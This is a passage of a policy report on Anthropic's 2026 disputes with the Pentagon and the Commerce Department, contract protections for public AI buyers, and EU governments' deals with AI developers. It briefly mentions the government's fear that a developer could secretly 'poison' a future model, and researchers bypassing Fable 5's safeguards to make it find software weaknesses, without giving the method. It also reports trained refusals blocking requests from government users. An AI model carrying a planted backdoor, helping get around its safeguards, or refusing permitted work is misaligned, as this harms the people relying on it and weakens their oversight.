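The government's account of the risk changed during the California case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written in a four-page assessment that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it has no access to models running on Pentagon systems. The government did not contest this, and relied instead on the possibility that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

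Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending all the measures before her. Lin (2026) noted in the order that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still lawfully switch to another supplier. The Pentagon's technology chief responded that the ban stood regardless, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

He was largely right about the Pentagon's own purchases, because the injunction did not cover section 4713. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under that section while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. MeriTalk,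 a trade publication on government technology, reported that the rulings together left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

The final rulings came a month apart and pointed in opposite directions:

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
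| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The law is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had taken an open position on contract terms | Yes. Claude might not perform as the Pentagon needed |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes. It made an example of a critic | No. It acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No. Nothing was so urgent that notice could not come first | Yes. Anthropic got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
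| Result | Designation void, and a permanent injunction | Designation stands |

Lin found serious faults in how the Pentagon had reached its decision. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the risk assessment that justified it the following Monday. Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Section 3252 requires letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but Hegseth's letters did not. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

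She also ruled against the agencies that had followed Trump's order, because they were carrying out an act of retaliation. But she rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown which limits he had crossed.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied on how Claude behaves. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with Katsas, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

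Lin had given evidence of this kind much less weight. The refusals she examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. She also considered an episode involving a military operation, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude but did not try to stop it. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

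The courts disagreed partly because the two statutes are worded differently. A company that openly insists on its terms is hard to describe as an "adversary", the term in one statute, but it is certainly "any person", the term in the other. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The difference in wording cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about free speech and fair procedure, since both applied the same Constitution to largely the same events.

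### A buyer's choice or a penalty?

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument as a buyer. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical tool, or set conditions on it, can create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander whose model refuses a task during an attack has the same problem whatever the developer's motives. Ending the direct agreement would not have removed the risk, because a contractor such as Palantir could still have supplied Claude inside its own software.

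Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already allow some control over subcontractors, and that Michael's assessment had not mentioned this concern. In March she had said that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

The timing gives each side some support. Hegseth first threatened the designation at a meeting on 24 February, tying it to the any-lawful-use term, two days before Amodei published his refusal. This fits the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract term mattered more than the speech. But Amodei had already argued for limits on military AI in a January essay and a newspaper interview. In his assessment, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. At the February meeting,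 Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and did not call the model unsafe.

On this evidence, ending the Pentagon agreement was a buyer's choice. The order to every agency looks like a penalty, because a chatbot at the housing finance regulator could not endanger troops. Hegseth's attempt to stop private companies from trading with Anthropic also looks like a penalty. The formal designation is harder to judge. It addressed a real worry about refusals, but the Pentagon did not explain why it needed a power designed for use against saboteurs, and Michael's email suggests he did not consider Anthropic one.

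On the majority's reading of section 4713, the government may exclude a company for refusing a term that the Pentagon considers essential. The government may not punish a company for criticising it, but calling the designation a penalty does not make the designation illegal.

### What the rulings mean for other developers

A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose its contract, and no court has suggested otherwise. The developer can be fairly confident that the defence secretary cannot bar its private customers from doing business with it, because the government conceded this and Lin struck down that part of Hegseth's post.

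The law on designations is less reassuring. Other courts need not follow Lin's reading of section 3252, because it is one trial judge's decision. The D.C. Circuit is the only court that reviews exclusions under section 4713, so its reading applies to developers nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. A defence secretary who wants to exclude another developer will probably use section 4713.

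Other agency heads can use that section too. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A civilian agency might, for example, try to use the section against a developer that rejects a data clause, but it would still have to show a risk to national security, which would be difficult for most civilian uses.

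The majority relied on trained restrictions, but other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. A company that accepted "any lawful use" in its contract could therefore still supply a model that declined a lawful order. The Pentagon has not treated those companies as risks. If that is because they signed the term, then whether they are designated depends more on their contracts than on how their models behave.

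The rulings also don't settle whether a president may order all agencies to drop a supplier. Lin found this order unlawful because it was retaliation and gave Anthropic no hearing. A president who gave neutral reasons and followed a fair procedure might succeed.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel had delayed the formal effect of its decision. The delay should make little practical difference, because the court never suspended the designation.

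The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still pending in October before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. If the Ninth Circuit upholds her reasoning on free speech and the D.C. Circuit keeps its own, the two courts will disagree about the same events, which is one of the usual reasons for the Supreme Court to hear a case.

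## What happens if the developer or its home government cuts off access?

The Pentagon chose to stop using Claude, but a public-sector customer can also lose a model it wants to keep. The developer may withdraw the model under its own terms, or the developer's home government may block access. In June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from providing its two most advanced models to any foreign user.

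### What do the standard terms allow?

A ministry that buys directly from a developer without negotiating gets the developer's business terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025. OpenAI's newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents, so a buyer should check the details against the current text.

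| Point | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ending without a breach | Anthropic on 30 days' notice, the customer at any time | No general right for either side |
| Ending for a serious breach | After 30 days to fix it | Same |
| Ending because the law forbids the service | Immediately, on notice | No separate term |
| Suspension | For security risks, misuse, a legal ban, a material rise in costs or the loss of a vendor | For a legal requirement, a breach by the customer or a security emergency |
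| Retiring or weakening a model | No notice period | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality; the customer has five business days to decide to leave |
| Changing the terms | 30 days' notice, or none if the law has changed | 30 days' notice of material changes, or less if the law requires it |
| Changing list prices | 30 days' notice | 14 days' notice |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Same, with some exceptions |

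Anthropic can end the service within a month without giving a reason. A European ministry could hardly replace it in that time, since bidders in an open competition normally get at least 30 days just to submit their offers. OpenAI's agreement offers more protection here because it commits the company to deliver for the whole term on the order form. ConductAtlas found the same commitment in the newer version of OpenAI's agreement.

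Both companies promise only reasonable efforts to warn a customer before a suspension. Anthropic also accepts no liability for any loss that a suspension causes, including lost data.

OpenAI's agreement gives government customers the same rights as everyone else, except where the law prohibits this. Terms that a ministry prints on its own purchase order have no effect. A ministry should instead put its protections in the order form, because the form ranks above the rest of the agreement and later changes to the standard terms generally do not apply to it once both sides have signed.

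### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners that use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software weaknesses, and the US government learned of their report.

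At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying them, the Miami Herald reported.

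Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its other models kept working. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned:

| Period | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone in a supported country | Selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
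| 26 to 30 June | None | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| From 1 July | Users worldwide, with cloud companies' customers following | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners, including foreign ones |

Foreign employees of the approved organisations could also use Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic promised to report security risks and work with the government on future releases. Cyber Security News (2026) noted that the Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

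Before customers regained access, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company maintained that the technique had never been a serious danger. It tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

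### Was the order lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

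Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. The department sends it privately, without having to publish a rule first. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The order also covered people who do not work for Russian or Chinese military intelligence, such as a Danish civil servant.

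It is also unclear whether using a model remotely is an export, because the user receives answers but never the model. The department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model's technology. The department's best reply is probably that a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers.

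Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### Europe's response

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that officials were examining the consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged quick action to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua, 2026, *EU official says Europe not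 security risk after U.S. AI access cut*).

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, raised the matter on 17 June at the G7 summit, with Anthropic's chief executive in the room. She said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reports that the EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency before the suspension, and that officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the following day. In these statements, the Commission did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a contract or EU law.

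Europeans had feared a cut-off of this kind for at least a year. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. It is unclear from these accounts who decided to disconnect Khan. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, adds that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, has also lost access to American digital services because of sanctions.

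### Is the supplier in breach?

Suppose a Dutch ministry had ordered a year of access to Fable 5 on 10 June, under Anthropic's standard terms. Its contract would be with the company's Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, and an arbitrator in Dublin would decide any dispute over money.

The ministry would first have to identify a contractual promise that Anthropic broke. The standard terms give it access to "the Services" but do not guarantee a particular model, and the ministry could still have used Claude Opus 4.8. It would have a much better case if it had negotiated an order form that named Fable 5, since Anthropic would then need a legal excuse for not providing that model.

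Anthropic's terms let it suspend or end the service if it "reasonably believes" that the law prohibits it from serving the customer. This wording makes the doubts about the order's legality much less useful to the ministry, because a company that receives a letter from a cabinet secretary threatening prosecution can reasonably believe that it must obey. That belief would still have been reasonable if a court had later set the order aside.

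Supplying the ministry through an Irish company does not avoid American export rules, because the Irish company gets the model from its American parent, and the rules treat any company incorporated outside the United States as foreign. Without a licence, Anthropic could not lawfully have given the model even to its own subsidiary. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws, but only listed ones, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

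Compliance clauses also favour the supplier here. Both sides promise to follow the laws that apply to them, and Anthropic's customers promise not to give anyone access that US law prohibits. The clause that requires a supplier to follow EU law therefore also helps it justify obeying its own government.

Anthropic could also rely on force majeure, an excuse for events outside a party's control. Irish law has no general force majeure rule, so whether the excuse applies depends on the contract's wording. Anthropic's clause covers a failure "to the extent caused by circumstances beyond its reasonable control", and OpenAI's expressly includes "governmental action".

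The ministry might argue that Anthropic caused the order through weak safeguards, but that would be hard to prove, since Anthropic reports that government testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The ministry might also point out that Lutnick required a licence rather than banning the service outright. Common-law courts usually expect a seller to make a reasonable effort to obtain an export licence before it claims to be excused. Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls in 18 days, which should count as reasonable effort, but a supplier that only waited might lose its excuse.

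An American city council would have a stronger claim than the Dutch ministry. The order did not forbid Anthropic from serving US citizens. The council lost access because Anthropic could not tell US citizens apart from its other customers, and an arbitrator might consider that within the company's control.

The result could also differ under another country's law. French law, for example, recognises force majeure only if the parties could not reasonably have foreseen the event when they signed. In early June 2026 few people would have predicted this order. A supplier that signs today will have more trouble arguing that a second order was unforeseeable, because the Commerce Department has expressly reserved the right to issue one.

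### Who pays, and can the buyer leave?

If the supplier has a valid excuse, the ministry gets no damages. A customer that pays by the token at least owes nothing for tokens it could not use. A customer with a minimum commitment is worse off, because OpenAI's force majeure clause does not excuse payments, so OpenAI could stop delivering while the customer still had to pay. Fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, and if the customer ends the agreement when OpenAI has not breached it, the unpaid part of the commitment is due immediately.

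Suppose a ministry has committed to spend €1.2 million in a year and has paid €500,000 when an order cuts off the model. If the ministry then ends the agreement, OpenAI could claim the remaining €700,000. The ministry would argue that it owes nothing for a service nobody may lawfully provide, and it might win, although the agreement's text supports OpenAI's claim.

Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer must give the company 30 days to fix a breach before leaving over it, so an interruption like the one in June, which lasted 19 days, would end before the customer could leave on that ground. The separate right to leave after a loss of functionality might apply, but only if an enforced withdrawal counts as an "update". A ministry could also use its right to switch under the EU Data Act, but the notice period might outlast the interruption.

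### What would have kept a ministry working?

Lawyers and officials have proposed several protections against a cut-off. Here is how each would have served a European ministry that used Fable 5 in June 2026:

| Protection | Would it have worked? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | No | Cheap, but no help against an immediate order |
| Older model from the same developer | Yes, for most work | Weaker results, and no protection if an order covers the whole company |
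| Second supplier | Yes, with a model already on sale | Two contracts and two sets of tests |
| Hosting in Europe | No | Often a higher price |
| Held copy of the model | Probably not | Theft, expensive hardware and a possible breach of export law |
| Open-weight model | Yes, if already installed | Hardware and skilled staff, usually for a less capable model |

Anthropic could not have given advance notice of an order that took effect when it arrived. Notice duties are still worth having for the developer's own decisions, such as retiring a model, and a ministry should ask for much more than 30 days' notice.

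The simplest protection was to switch to another Claude model, Opus 4.8, which remained available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers to check their data rules, commitments to others and testing procedures before switching. A ministry that had already tested Opus 4.8 could have switched the same evening. But an ordinary model was a poor substitute for organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their software.

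A second supplier protects a ministry if one company gets into trouble with its government, but two American suppliers are less independent of each other than they appear. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still on sale, but the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A European supplier would reduce the risk of one government restricting both suppliers, though European AI companies have fallen behind and the continent lacks large data centres and power generation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

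The ministry has to keep the second connection working, whichever supplier it chooses. It could send 5 percent of its requests to the backup model, which would show every day that the backup works. If the ministry spends €1 million a year on its main model and prices are similar, this would move about €50,000 of spending to the backup. The larger cost is testing every important task on both models.

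Hosting in Europe would have made no difference, because the order depended on users' nationality, not the servers' location. The French AI and Digital Council thinks that servers on French soil could give France some leverage in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off. Local hosting is more useful for complying with data protection law.

The most ambitious idea is an escrow agreement, under which the developer would deposit the model's weights with a neutral third party, which would release them to the ministry if the service stopped. Software buyers have used such agreements for decades, but an AI developer would be risking its most valuable asset, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order arrived, so the weights would probably not have been deposited yet.

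The legal difficulty is greater still, because the US government would have a firmer legal basis for stopping the handover of a held copy than it had for Lutnick's June order. The doubts about that order concern remote access, where the user never receives the technology. Handing over the weights looks much more like an ordinary export, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. A copy already running on the ministry's own servers would be harder to stop, but few developers are likely to offer one to a foreign customer.

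A ministry that had already downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it whatever the US government decided. For some tasks, such models were nearly as capable as the leading American ones. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software weaknesses as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. As the ban ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. The ministry would have to provide its own security and safeguards, and some governments will not accept a Chinese model for sensitive work. A downloaded open-weight model is probably the most dependable backup for summarising letters or drafting replies.

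A contract can also settle in advance who pays during an interruption and when the buyer may leave. The following clause is invented:

> **Invented continuity clause**
>
> 1. *Notice.* If a law or government order stops the Supplier from providing the Model, the Supplier shall tell the Buyer within 24 hours, unless the order forbids this.
> 2. *Substitute.* The Supplier shall immediately offer the most capable model that it may lawfully provide and that has passed the Buyer's tests, at that model's normal price.
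> 3. *Payment.* The Buyer owes nothing for the Model while it is unavailable, and any minimum spend falls in proportion.
> 4. *Licence.* The Supplier shall promptly apply for any licence that would allow it to resume supply.
> 5. *Exit.* If the interruption lasts more than 14 days, the Buyer may end the order immediately, with a refund of prepaid fees and no further charge.

With this clause and a tested substitute, the Dutch ministry could have moved to Opus 4.8 on the night of 12 June and paid only for what it used. It could have ended the contract from 27 June, four days before Fable 5 returned. If the limit had been 30 days, it would never have gained that right. Suppliers will probably resist the payment term most, because they offer discounts for a guaranteed minimum spend. A ministry that insists on the term may therefore have to accept a higher price per token.

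## What have EU countries agreed with AI developers on their own?

Several EU governments have made their own deals with AI developers, mostly to bring ChatGPT into schools or homes. The public announcements of these deals contain few of the terms that would matter in a dispute.

### Greece's memorandum with OpenAI

The Greek government and OpenAI signed a memorandum called "OpenAI for Greece" in Thessaloniki on 5 September 2025. Its main project is a school pilot of ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for educational institutions. The Onassis Foundation, a Greek charity, funds the pilot and leads it day to day. OpenAI (2025) expected the programme to spread across the school system if the pilot succeeded.

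Without the text, even the list of parties is uncertain. OpenAI named Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis among the signatories, but the Onassis Foundation lists only the education minister, its own president and two OpenAI executives. *Χρήση εργαλείων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στη δημόσια δευτεροβάθμια εκπαίδευση* (2026), by two members of parliament from the opposition party PASOK, also lists Endeavor Greece, which supports start-ups, as a party. OpenAI described a separate memorandum with Endeavor, due to be signed a day later.

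The pilot covers 20 upper-secondary schools and had three planned stages:

- **October to November 2025:** teachers learn to use the tool.
- **December 2025 to February 2026:** teachers use it in their own work.
- **March to June 2026:** pupils use it for assignments and projects under supervision.

The PASOK members cite press reports of a fourth stage, in which whole schools would use ChatGPT Edu during 2026–27. On 10 July, Politis' *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους* (2026) still described the pilot as under way.

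OpenAI announced that the schools would reflect Greece's regional and social diversity. According to the Onassis Foundation, they include six of its own public high schools and some "model" and "experimental" schools. If those schools have stronger pupils than average, good results there would be weak evidence for expanding the programme to every school. Members of parliament have asked for the ministry's selection criteria, which would help show whether they do.

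### Requests for the Greek text

Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights organisation, asked the education ministry for the memorandum on 8 September 2025, three days after the signing. It also requested the documents it believed the ministry should have prepared under Greece's data protection law and its 2022 law on AI in public bodies (Homo Digitalis, 2025). Greek authorities normally have 20 days to answer such a request.

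By 30 March 2026, the ministry had still not replied, according to Homo Digitalis (2026). That day, 22 organisations and experts, including Homo Digitalis, published an open letter to the minister. They asked which data the programme collected from pupils and why, which private companies managed the data, and whether the ministry had considered open-source alternatives.

Members of parliament filed three formal requests for the memorandum in April. One member filed the first on 3 April, in the Hellenic Parliament's *Σοβαρά ερωτήματα διαφάνειας και προστασίας προσωπικών δεδομένων* (2026), and the PASOK members filed the second on 7 April. Four other members filed the third on 20 April, in the Hellenic Parliament's *Εισαγωγή εργαλείων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στη δημόσια εκπαίδευση* (2026), and wrote that Homo Digitalis was still waiting. It is unclear whether the ministry has since released the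 text.

The public therefore cannot tell what the memorandum contains on EU law or on ending the partnership. Fotopoulou's *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?* describes the memorandum as not legally binding. It also calls September 2027 "quite far off", without explaining what happens then. A two-year memorandum would expire that month, but Fotopoulou may have meant something else.

The arrangement almost certainly involves more than the non-binding memorandum. Somebody must have accepted OpenAI's terms of service before teachers could log in, and there should normally be a GDPR processing contract too. Those documents probably matter more than the memorandum, because they would determine who can end the service and what happens to the pupils' conversations. The members of parliament also asked for the processing contract, the data protection impact assessment and the identity of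 the data controller. If the Onassis Foundation is OpenAI's customer, the ministry may have no contractual right of its own to end the service.

The announcements are a poor guide to legal compliance. The Onassis Foundation called the platform "fully compliant" with the GDPR, while OpenAI said only that ChatGPT Edu "supports GDPR compliance". OpenAI's wording is more accurate because compliance also depends on how the schools use the tool and on their legal basis for using pupils' data.

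Fotopoulou reports that the Greek state has ruled out using the AI for student assessment, which would help to keep the pilot outside the AI Act's high-risk category. But a briefing note from the prime minister, quoted by the PASOK members, lists producing assessment material among the teachers' uses. Writing a test is different from marking one, and teachers need clear rules on where the limit lies. Greece announced its first comprehensive rules for AI in schools on 14 May, according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα σχολεία* (2026). The pupils' stage should have started more than two months earlier.

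The AI Act gives open-source developers some exemptions, but it does not require ministries to prefer their products. This weakens one part of the critics' case, the suggestion by the four members who wrote on 20 April that the Act steers schools towards open models.

The same ministry was much more open about EDUPLAN.AI, a €3 million system for predicting how many teachers each school will need. It launched an international tender in April 2026. The tender documents expressly require compliance with the AI Act, and the minister described them in her reply to a parliamentary question, the Greek Ministry of Education's *Απάντηση στην Ερώτηση με αριθμ. πρωτ. 4712/23-4-2026* (2026). The tender also mentioned a platform on which parents, teachers and pupils would rate schools. On 29 April, six days after the question, the buyer announced that it had included this passage by mistake. Because the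 documents were public, readers could spot the error before anyone signed a contract.

The ministry has nevertheless agreed to another memorandum. ERED's *AI Enters Greek Digital Tutoring* describes this one, with Microsoft, for a free digital assistant for pupils preparing for national language exams.

### Malta's year of ChatGPT Plus

Malta's agreement covers the whole population. Deputy Prime Minister Ian Borg travelled to Silicon Valley to sign it, and the parties announced it on 16 May 2026. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026) calls it a contract. Anyone who completes a free online course from the University of Malta gets a year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version. Applicants need an account with Malta's online identity system, according to Min's *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens*. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public body, manages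 the subscriptions.

The parties have not disclosed the price. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so a year's subscription for every resident would cost about $130 million at retail, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026). The real cost is probably much lower, since OpenAI presumably gave a discount and many residents will never take the course. Emerging Europe reports that part of a €100 million fund in Malta's 2026 budget went to the partnership, so taxpayers seem to be paying at least some of the cost.

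Each person's one-year subscription begins after the course, so the first ones should run out around the middle of 2027. When the deal was announced, neither the Maltese economy minister nor OpenAI explained what would happen when the subscriptions ended. If 100,000 people complete the course, renewing all their subscriptions at the retail price would cost Malta $24 million a year. If the government declined and a fifth of them paid to renew, OpenAI would collect $4.8 million a year from Maltese households.

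Pierre-Carl Langlais, a French AI researcher quoted by Emerging Europe, compares this to cloud companies giving away credits until a customer is locked in. The comparison is only partly convincing, because moving a ministry's databases to another cloud can take months, while a person can open a competitor's chatbot in a minute. The university course also covers AI in general, so Malta could presumably pair it with another product. But habits and saved conversations will keep some people with ChatGPT, which is clearly in OpenAI's interest.

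Data protection is a more serious gap. Emerging Europe found that the parties had not published in full the terms on processing, storing and training on people's prompts. OpenAI has normally trained on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out, but it does not train on those from ChatGPT Edu by default. Malta could have negotiated the stricter rule for everyone in the programme, but participants cannot tell from the announcement whether it did.

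It is also unclear whether Malta held a competition. It would normally have needed one if the price was above the EU threshold.

### Estonia, Slovakia and other partnerships

Estonia announced its AI Leap programme in February 2025 and planned to give ChatGPT Edu to 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers from that September. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* puts the budget at €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A ministry with two possible suppliers can reject bad terms more easily, though it is unclear what Estonia gained from talking to both.

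The Slovak Ministry of Education has secured 20,000 ChatGPT Edu licences for university faculties that train teachers. The licences are free for students and staff during 2026. The offer as announced does not extend into 2027, when some trainee teachers may still be partway through courses built around the tool.

Greece, Estonia and Slovakia take part in "Education for Countries", a programme that OpenAI announced in January 2026 together with four governments outside the EU. The PASOK members found no detailed announcement of Greece's participation on the education ministry's website, although OpenAI's site quoted the Greek minister. One argument for negotiating jointly is that OpenAI knows what it has offered each country, while a ministry may know only its own terms.

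In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany", a deal between the two companies to offer AI services to the public sector. A German agency that wants the service still needs its own contract, in which it can negotiate compliance and exit terms. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with the French AI developer Mistral that sets the terms for later orders. As with other French public contracts, the ministry should be able to terminate it in the public interest. Luxembourg's government has also announced a partnership with Mistral.

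The four deals with OpenAI that governments made for schools, universities or citizens compare as follows:

| Point | Greece | Malta | Estonia | Slovakia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Memorandum reportedly not; service terms unclear | Reportedly a contract | Unclear | Unclear |
| Competition held? | Unclear | Unclear | Talks with two developers; formal competition unclear | Unclear |
| Data protection terms | General claims about the GDPR | Not published in full | Unclear | Unclear |
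| Duration | Unclear, possibly until September 2027 | One year per person | From September 2025, end unclear | Licences for 2026 |
| Ending | Unclear | No announced plan for the second year | Unclear | No announced plan after 2026 |
| Text public? | Not by 20 April 2026 | Not in full by May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

### Who can see an agreement, and who can challenge it?

EU law gives the public no general right to documents held by national governments. Each country has its own access law, so a journalist might obtain an agreement in one capital and not in another. EU law does, however, give certain people rights to particular information:

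| Who | What they can normally obtain | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil or parent | The pupil's own data, the purposes of its use, who controls it and the safeguards for transfers abroad | Complain to the data protection authority or sue |
| Journalist or campaign group | Whatever national access law allows | Challenge a refusal in court |
| Rival developer | A public award notice, if the deal is a contract above the EU threshold | Ask a review body to cancel an illegal award |
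| Data protection authority | The processing contract, the impact assessment and access to the data | Order changes, stop the processing or impose fines |
| National audit office | The contracts and payments of the bodies it audits | Report to parliament and the public |

A Greek parent could therefore get answers to several of the parliamentary questions without seeing the memorandum. The school or ministry has to tell the family who controls the data, how long it keeps them, and how to get a copy of any transfer safeguards. But the parent could not use these rights to learn the price or see the termination clause.

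Competitors have the strongest remedy against an unlawful purchase because they can ask for the contract to be cancelled. However, EU law lets countries bar these requests six months after signature. If a ministry secretly signs a €2 million chatbot contract on 1 April, a competitor that discovers the price in November may be too late to have it cancelled, though it might still claim damages. Campaign groups usually cannot use this procedure because it is for companies with an interest in winning the contract, so a group like Homo Digitalis would have to rely on access law or a data protection complaint.

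A genuine memorandum does not lead to an award notice. A rival could argue that the deal is really a purchase, but would first need to know its terms. Auditors may have a similar problem in Greece, where a private foundation, not the ministry, funds the pilot.

### Reasons for keeping terms secret

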